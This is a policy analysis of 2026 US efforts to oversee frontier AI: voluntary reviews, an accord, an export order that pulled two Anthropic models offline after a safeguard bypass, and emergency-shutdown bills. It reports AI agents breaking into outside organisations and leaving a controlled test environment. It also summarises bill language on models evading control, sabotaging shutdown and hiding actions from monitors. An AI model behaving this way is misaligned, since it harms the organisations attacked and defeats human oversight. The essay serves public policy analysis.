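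Altman later said that the government had run tests and raised problems for OpenAI to address, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Debuts New Model Following Input From US Government*. He also said the company had made "many changes" during the talks, but he didn't say what they were (Smillie 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*), so they could have closed a serious gap or adjusted a few settings. This is the nearest thing to a documented case of government testing that changed a release, but the evidence comes from the head of the company, who wanted customers to believe the model was safe and officials to believe he had cooperated.

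The government may also have had a financial interest of its own. According to Quartz (2026), Altman confirmed that OpenAI and the administration were discussing whether the government might take a stake in the company, though he disputed details of the press reports. If it took a stake, the government would be reviewing models from a company it partly owned as well as models from that company's competitors.

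OpenAI was legally free to refuse the request. But earlier in June the Commerce Department had used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, so OpenAI could see what officials might do if it refused. OpenAI had also confidentially filed to go public, which made it a bad time for an open fight with the government.

### The unpublished framework

The June order was supposed to replace this improvisation with a regular process. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but notes that it creates substantial government procedures, including the classified tests and the review window. Under the order, a developer can ask whether its model is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model", give the government early access to it, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get it next. Altman's complaint about picking customers therefore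 applies to the permanent system too, although the company is supposed to share in that choice.

BGR reports that some in the industry wanted to cut the government's period of early access to 14 days, but the limit ended up at 30. This limit covers only the time before the trusted partners receive the model. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have it before the public does, and the whole GPT-5.6 delay fell in that second stage.

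On 4 August, companies met at the White House to review the framework officials had written to carry out the order. Those present agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026). Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had decided to share the details only with companies that might take part. So the public doesn't know which models are covered or who the trusted partners are. It was also unclear whether foreign governments were eligible, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

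OpenAI then submitted GPT-6 Astra for voluntary review before its September launch. Altman called the review a "productive process" at a G20 meeting where Lutnick interviewed him (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026)). In July he had said he wanted the process to be "understandable, fair and quick". His praise suggests that the process had become smoother for OpenAI, but he had good reason to be polite to officials who would review his next model. The public can't judge whether the process is fair without seeing the framework.

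### The accord, the evaluators and the new task force

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, deals with how companies control their models all year round. Its signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of checks:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
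- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets problems fixed
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody acts on them.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord's text says turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the accord doesn't set up a common auditor or a single testing method. One company's audit could therefore be much easier to pass than another's, and a company that failed could still release its model.

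On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on a timetable, which had taken them two months to settle. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. CNA reports that they "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the January date too.

Embedded evaluators could learn more than government testers do, because they would work inside a company and could watch training and internal use. A two-week test of a finished model misses most of this. Amodei and Altman both promised in September to admit such evaluators, and the accord's third layer encourages other companies to do something similar. But these are public promises, and nobody can sue a company for limiting what its evaluators see, which thezvi says the labs have done.

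On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. The force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so the report is due around the start of February. An administration task force on AI took part in the December meeting about the accord. Coordination could help, since OpenAI had to satisfy several agencies in June without knowing in advance which ones, but Clayton's appointment creates no power to stop a release.

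### What the agreements are worth

Voluntary agreements have been much faster than legislation. Sunak had the companies' promises a month after setting up his task force, whereas the European Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models until more than five years after proposing the act. Agreements are also easier to adapt as the technology changes. Officials worried a lot about biological weapons in 2023, but by 2026 hacking had become the more urgent concern, and testers could shift their focus without a change in the law.

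A cooperative company will also explain its model and send engineers to fix problems, as OpenAI did in July. A company that expects a fine for every flaw might have its lawyers answer instead. This advantage depends on trust, and officials weaken it when they get cooperation by threatening to compel it. An article on Mondaq argues that taking part in the White House framework may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and scrutiny on national security grounds.

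Such pressure makes it harder for a company to withdraw, but it also removes some protections a law would provide. The June order says it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court. If officials keep asking a company to wait, the company may have no formal decision to appeal. If they approve a dangerous model because they like its owner, the public has no obvious way to challenge the approval.

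A company can easily change a voluntary promise, as Anthropic did with its safety policy. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped this pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

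Anthropic had an understandable reason for letting its pledge lapse when competitors are close. If it stopped while a less careful company carried on, it would lose customers and influence, and the dangerous model might arrive just as soon. But competition tempts companies to release too early, so a pledge with this exception gives little protection when people need it most. The leading American labs are only months apart, so the exception could apply most of the time.

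Anthropic could still slow down after dropping the pledge, as its training delay in the autumn showed, but outsiders could no longer count on a pause. A company less interested in safety seems unlikely to keep a more demanding promise for longer. Amodei now wants a law that binds every American frontier company, which would remove much of the reason for the exception.

Governments can withdraw too. Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement by signing an order, and a later president could end the current framework the same way. Because the framework is secret, the public might not notice if officials stopped using it.

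## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that no foreigner could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Mythos stayed off for about two weeks and Fable for almost three. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

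### From launch to relaunch

Anthropic launched the two models, Fable and Mythos, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model, but Fable, the public version, has strong safeguards against dangerous requests. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defending computer systems, could use it.

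Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, 12 June. Both models were offline worldwide by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Anthropic's older models kept running.

Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that after two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick let Anthropic offer Mythos to more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could use it too. But Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

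| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small group of partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Over 100 approved US institutions |
| 1 July | The public | Approved US institutions, with talks about adding others |

In his letter of 30 June, which Mint quotes, Lutnick listed what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks in the models and deal with them
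- work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models
- tell the government about any malicious activity.

He also reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. The commitment on future models could matter most because it gives officials some influence over releases Anthropic hasn't planned yet, though nobody has said how much influence.

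### Two accounts of the flaw

Anthropic and the administration largely agree that the episode began when another company found a way around Fable's safeguards and the government heard about it. Anthropic has confirmed that the company was Amazon. As a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, Amazon had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the administration's account as given by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated the bypass and that it made a cyber weapon usable. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused because it put its consumer product ahead of safety. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them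 for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Officials reportedly listened to Amodei's arguments but thought Amazon's findings were proof enough.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that night, that the letter contained no details and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. It called the bypass narrow and said the technique had exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Before the launch, Anthropic, the American and British governments and several outside firms had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

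Anthropic published more evidence on 30 June. It had given the same task to several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and they found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, even its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic didn't address the alleged refusal in either post.

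Anthropic has the better public evidence on how severe the flaw was, although it ran the tests itself. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the White House to lift the restrictions. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the government had found inadequate. But strong safeguards can still have a dangerous flaw, and officials may have had evidence they couldn't publish.

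The two sides may also have been applying different tests. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes an incremental-risk test from a capability test. Under the incremental-risk test, a government restricts a model only if it lets an adversary do much more than other available tools already allow. Under the capability test, a sensitive ability is enough to justify restricting a model, even if other available tools have the same ability.

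Anthropic's defence works only under the incremental-risk test. There is a serious argument for the capability test, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, and a government that waits for proof may act too late. But nearly every frontier model has some sensitive ability, so this test could cover almost all of them. The administration hasn't said which test it used. If Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 is right, neither test explains why the government restricted Fable but not GPT-5.5, because the incremental-risk test would have left both on sale and the capability test would have restricted both.

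Lutnick's letter gave a third explanation, or at least a different emphasis. Freifeld reported for Reuters that Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Semafor reported that the government also thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, apparently including a South Korean telecoms company. Hoefer mentions a report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but that report had only one source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the issue.

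Worries about China would help explain why the order covered Mythos. A way around Fable's safeguards is a reason to withdraw Fable, but hardly a reason to take Mythos away from vetted partners who were meant to have access to its hacking abilities. Worries about China would also explain why Mythos, the more dangerous model, came back first, and only for a list of American institutions. This is a guess, because the government has never published its reasons.

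### Why a rule about foreigners affected everyone

The Commerce Department controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its Bureau of Industry and Security normally restricts a product by publishing a rule. The bureau can act faster by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company, without public consultation, that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before publishing a broader rule. It had never used one to control access to an AI model.

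Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The regulation 15 CFR 744.22(b) lets the bureau require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end user" in a country of concern. The statute 50 USC 4817(b)(1) allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

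The regulation was a poor fit. It concerns a limited set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick required a licence for exports "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Even a hospital in Canada therefore needed a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that he didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

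Export rules also cover sharing technology with some people inside the United States. Under the deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner on American soil is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. Releasing it to a Canadian engineer who works in San Francisco on a temporary visa counts as an export to Canada. If she becomes a US permanent resident, the rule no longer covers her.

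Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality and residence status of every user, but people sign up for an AI service with little more than an email address. The R Street Institute points out that users can easily disguise their location, and that an American could pass the model's answers to a foreigner. The order took effect immediately, under threat of criminal charges (PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*), and switching the models off was the only quick way to comply.

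Anthropic's foreign employees lost access too. Rozenshtein warned that a control on the weights could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Lutnick exempted these employees two weeks later.

The worldwide shutdown was therefore a side effect of how Anthropic signs up its customers. Export law doesn't let the government stop one American from selling a service to another, so if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Americans could have kept using Fable. AI companies now have a reason to build such checks. If they do, a similar order would still keep a model from foreigners but would do much less to protect Americans from a premature release at home.

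### Whether using a model is an export

A company probably doesn't export anything when its model answers a question from abroad, because the user doesn't receive the weights, source code or design. Harvard Law Review notes that a "release" under the regulations has to reveal the underlying technology, and that the bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't a release. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treat remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on the bureau's website at the end of June.

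Congress also seemed to think the bureau lacked this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which the bureau had lobbied for, but according to WilmerHale it still wasn't law in mid-November.

Supporters of the order have two main replies. One is that a model's answers can be exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably includes some of what a model writes, such as help with a cyberattack. But this would justify blocking only those particular answers, and Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, including harmless answers such as recipes.

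The other reply is that access gradually gives the technology away. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek do this. Harvard Law Review answers by comparing AI models to ordinary software, which companies usually distribute as object code that computers can run but people can't easily read. A determined expert can work backwards from object code to something like the source code, yet the regulations don't count giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. If that risk doesn't make sharing object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make giving access to a model one.

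The department's authority is clearest for the weights, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The Biden administration put weights on the control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule and formally did so in November 2026. A control on the weights wouldn't affect customers anyway, because they never receive them.

Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face. Harvard Law Review called it a considerable stretch to treat a chat with a model as a release. The Review's assessment seems more accurate for ordinary users, especially those in the United States. An order that covered only the weights and a few kinds of dangerous answers would have been easier to defend, but it wouldn't have taken Fable offline.

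### A lawsuit and twelve questions

Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion had built its platform on Fable. The company asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers, and that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which a separate law on emergency economic powers protects from trade restrictions.

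Legion dropped the case once it had access again. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Legion's lawyer, who said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No court has ruled on that question. A judge can suspend an order within days in an emergency, but a full ruling usually takes much longer than the 18 days this order was in force. The department could therefore issue several such orders before any court decides whether it has the power to do so.

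Four House members, two from each party, had written to Lutnick on 18 June. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) contains their twelve questions. They asked whether other public models had the same ability, whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw voluntarily, and who would decide when to restore access. They also pointed out that the statute Lutnick cited requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the government identifies a technology for control, and asked whether he had taken these steps and, if not, why he thought he could skip them.

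They asked for a reply by 26 June, and the department doesn't seem to have published one. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, addressed some of the same points at a July House hearing covered by S&P Global (2026). He said no interagency review had taken place and that an "is informed" letter didn't require one. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but they don't have to approve a letter that imposes a licence requirement.

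Members of both parties were unhappy with this. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to single companies. The bureau wanted to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, and Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he didn't think more regulation meant more national security.

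### The Pentagon dispute and the charge of political motive

Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court when the letter arrived. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), but the two sides later disagreed over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that its models wouldn't control fully autonomous weapons or help with mass surveillance inside the United States, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

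In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) recounts that on 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred the company's products from the Pentagon's supply chain. He had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had never before applied to an American company.

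Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August a federal judge in California found one designation baseless and called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The courts could disagree partly because the laws differ. The first statute deals with an "adversary" who might compromise a military system, while the second covers "any person" who might manipulate one (Mondaq (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*).

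The appeals court found it reasonable to worry that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation. It also found "no causal connection" between the designation and Anthropic's public statements about AI, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority thought Hegseth acted because the contract talks had failed. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to grant a rehearing, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

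Given this history, many observers suspected that the June order was another punishment. The R Street Institute accused the government of applying export controls selectively to a company it disliked. Frenkel and Swanson wrote in the New York Times that the order was the second time the administration had targeted Anthropic. Hegseth added to the suspicion by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Rozenshtein also noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

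The administration says it acted because of the risk, and only after Anthropic refused to cooperate. Sacks said the administration valued Anthropic's technical abilities and thought the problem "should be easily resolved". When members of Congress asked Kessler about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, he declined to confirm it and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks.

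Some of the evidence supports the administration. The warning came from one of Anthropic's investors, and Lutnick, not Hegseth, issued the order. He lifted it within three weeks, which a government trying to hurt the company would have had little reason to do. Two weeks after the order, officials also held back GPT-5.6, although they did so by asking OpenAI, without threatening prosecution. But a long ban on a leading American model could have shaken confidence in the whole industry, so even a hostile administration might have wanted to end it quickly. In the California ruling, a judge found retaliation against Anthropic, but that related case concerned a different department and decision.

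The evidence doesn't settle whether the decision was honest or vindictive, largely because of the secrecy around it. Without a standard, outsiders can hardly tell which it was. If the department had published one in advance and shown that Fable failed it, Anthropic's critics in government would have had a good answer to the charge of vindictiveness.

### The letter as an emergency brake

Lutnick's letter took a model with hundreds of millions of potential users offline in less than seven hours. The European Commission, by contrast, spent months asking questions about the July break-ins. A Commerce Department spokesman defended the episode partly by citing its speed, which is valuable if criminals may already be using a flaw.

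But Fable had already been on sale for three days, so the letter was a recall and couldn't undo what users had done with it. The recall worked only because Anthropic ran the models on its own servers. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit, told Reuters it was unclear how the administration would handle Chinese models in the American market with equally dangerous abilities and weaker safeguards.

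The letter was also a very broad remedy. Anthropic's security partners lost a tool for finding flaws in important software before attackers do. European officials complained to Semafor about depending on decisions made in Washington. The R Street Institute called the order an effective advertisement for other countries to build their own AI.

Anthropic eventually trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If the original flaw was minor, as Anthropic maintains, users gave up some usefulness for very little extra safety, but the tradeoff was worthwhile if the administration is right that the flaw was serious.

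Without a standard, Anthropic also had to work out in private talks what would satisfy officials, and other developers learned almost nothing about how to avoid a similar letter. Anthropic warned that recalling models over any narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments", since nobody knows how to build perfect safeguards. The government never said whether it would apply such a rule.

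Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a possible standard for scoring jailbreaks. Each would be scored on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker can use it, and how easily people can find it. Officials could require a recall above a certain score. This would be an improvement, but by Anthropic's account the June flaw would get a low score for what it adds, and the administration would presumably have scored it much higher, so somebody other than the developer would have to do the scoring.

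Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could instead use its category for new technologies to publish the technical features that make a model subject to control. Developers could then check their models before launch. Hoefer thinks the missing piece is a published rule for which CAISI test results lead to which restrictions.

There is a good argument for some secrecy at first, because explaining the flaw in public on 12 June would have taught it to attackers. But that doesn't justify keeping the details from Anthropic, which had to fix the flaw, or withholding all the reasons once it had done so. Lutnick's order had no expiry date. An emergency order could instead take effect at once and lapse after two weeks unless officials gave the company their evidence and a chance to reply before someone independent.

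Anthropic doesn't object to the government having the power to block models. Days before the letter, Amodei had called for the government to be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Members of Congress have since proposed writing a similar power into law.

The threat of another letter pressures companies to take part in the voluntary review under Trump's June order. Kessler told the House that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow that process.

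The episode may lead the next company that finds a jailbreak to report it only to the developer. Amazon's researchers discovered a problem in a partner's product, and after the government heard about it, Amazon's own cloud customers lost the model for weeks.

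## The 2026 agent incidents and the bills to stop dangerous models

When Lutnick took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, he stretched export law because no American statute let him order a dangerous model off the market. Members of Congress from both parties have proposed such a statute. Their bills got more attention that summer, after AI agents (models that carry out long tasks without constant human supervision) broke into outside organisations during tests. None of the bills had passed by the November elections.

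### Break-ins during tests

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Roll Call reported that the agent was a combination of OpenAI models, including an unreleased one. OpenAI said it had been measuring how well its models could hack and had prompted them to attempt complex attacks. It called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident" and promised stronger protections around future training and tests. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. Neither company reported any deaths or injuries.

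OpenAI and later Anthropic paused training for a few weeks, and each decided how long to pause. The industry also faced a Senate inquiry, an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission and a hearing in Australia. Inquiries like these can produce evidence for a law, but they don't keep a model off the market in the meantime.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Two bills with powers to block dangerous models reached the House on 23 July, days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in. One was the FRONTIER Act, the frontier safety part of Obernolte and Trahan's June draft.

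The emergency power is in section 8 of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

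- gives help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination that the danger exists. Normally the Secretary must first warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. The order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the department then has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must support the order with "adequate evidence". A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can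 renew it only with a new finding.

The Secretary could restrict a model only in part, for example by barring certain users or suspending one function until the developer adds a safeguard. The Secretary must also state in each order what would end it. A company that disobeys risks a penalty of $10 million for each day of the violation, and anyone who wilfully disobeys risks up to ten years in prison.

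The department might hear of a danger from private evaluators. *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*, a supportive analysis, explains that these evaluators would judge whether the safety practices of "very large" developers are adequate. Those are developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Other large developers would only need an audit of whether they follow their own framework. An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Secretary. An evaluator could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a good enough fix. This gives evaluators a reason to report problems, even with an important client's model.

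It is less clear who in government would read the warnings. The June draft would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast. The FRONTIER Act relies on a new under secretary, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint. One critical analysis is titled *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

### A kill switch that needs an incident first

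Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power to slow or shut down a system "that can cause catastrophic harm". *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (Politico, 2026) refers to models the government "deems too dangerous".

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident has occurred". Unintended conduct by a model counts if it kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. The government could also act before a disaster, because some incidents count even if they do no damage. These include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, hiding its actions from a monitoring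 system or pursuing a goal that nobody gave it.

The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that it doesn't apply to the Hugging Face break-in. The department could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. Press reports linked the bill to the incident, but the sponsors may not have had this case in mind, because the bill's text is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed its role. In Kingdon's terms, Lieu had a proposal ready when the problem arrived, but it didn't fit the problem very well.

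### Proposals from senators and from Anthropic

In 2025, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a law that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI and evaluate the risk of incidents such as loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Hawley told reporters that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it".

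A more powerful group of senators began drafting a bill that would let the government block certain unsafe models. They were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on unnamed aides and others close to the talks. Developers would have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Companies could challenge the government's decisions in federal court. The senators hadn't settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests.

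Anthropic also wrote a bill. Politico reported on 16 October that the company had quietly shown it to lawmakers, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. To suspend a model under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of the same size as in the FRONTIER Act, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other part of the government could suspend a model's development or use.

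In The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, a company spokesperson says the company's draft bill turns the "Advanced AI Framework" it had promoted since June into legal text. The framework calls for developers to test their models, publish the findings and give independent evaluators access. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

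| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Standard of proof | Remedy | Appeal | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025) | None; covers advanced AI generally | Energy Department runs the tests | None reported | Testing and risk evaluation | None reported | Not passed |
| FRONTIER Act | "Present or impending" risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Secretary of Commerce | Preliminary determination, then written finding; "adequate evidence" at a hearing | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Department hearing; federal court after a final order | Not passed |
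| AI Kill Switch Act | Incident outside testing, such as 10 deaths, $100 million in damage or loss of control | Secretary of Homeland Security | None stated | Proportionate steps, up to a shutdown | Petition within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days | Not passed |
| Thune-Klobuchar-Cruz draft | Unsafe model | Government, details unsettled | Unsettled | Block release | Federal court | Talks stalled in September |
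| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable, imminent risk of the same size as in the FRONTIER Act | Federal judge, if Commerce asks | Not reported | Suspend release or use | Not reported | Shown to lawmakers by October |
| Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act | No reported change | No reported change | No reported change | No reported change | No reported change | In preparation |

### One jailbreak and no damage

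Suppose a company sells a frontier model with strong hacking skills, and a security firm reports one way around its safeguards. As far as anyone knows, no criminal has used that method. Whether the government could block the model would depend on which proposal had become law.

Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would first have to show that the danger was of a kind the bill covers. Help with a cyber weapon counts only if it isn't publicly available, and the bill doesn't settle whether help that competing models also give is publicly available. The company would say it is, as Anthropic did about Fable in June. But a separate exemption for information that people can find elsewhere applies only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". Commerce could argue from this that a competitor's chatbot doesn't count as a public source.

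The next question would be how much damage an attack using the jailbreak could do. Suppose government testers think it would destroy $50,000 worth of data at each business it reached. If it could reach 5,000 businesses, the damage would be $250 million, and Commerce couldn't block the model. If it could reach 40,000 through a program they all used, the damage would be $2 billion, and Commerce might be able to block the model. Sales lost while the businesses' computers were down might not count, because the bill covers only damage to property or loss of property.

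The risk must also be imminent. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so a risk can qualify even if nobody is planning an attack. The model is on sale and the jailbreak works, so the risk arguably exists already. With the $2 billion estimate, Commerce could probably issue a provisional order. A judge might later object that this interpretation makes "imminent" almost meaningless, but no judge could normally review the order until it became final.

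Anthropic's draft uses the same figures but could easily lead to the opposite result. If it leaves "imminent" undefined, a judge might give the word its ordinary meaning and ask whether a disaster was about to happen. Commerce would probably lose unless it had evidence that, for example, a criminal group was preparing to use the jailbreak against hospitals.

The AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't let officials block the model, because no covered incident has occurred and a security firm's jailbreak would normally count as testing. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give officials test results, but they would presumably need another power to keep the model off the market. The Senate draft might let them block it if the final text covered cyberattacks, though Cruz has described the talks as about biological and nuclear threats.

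### Whether the thresholds are too high

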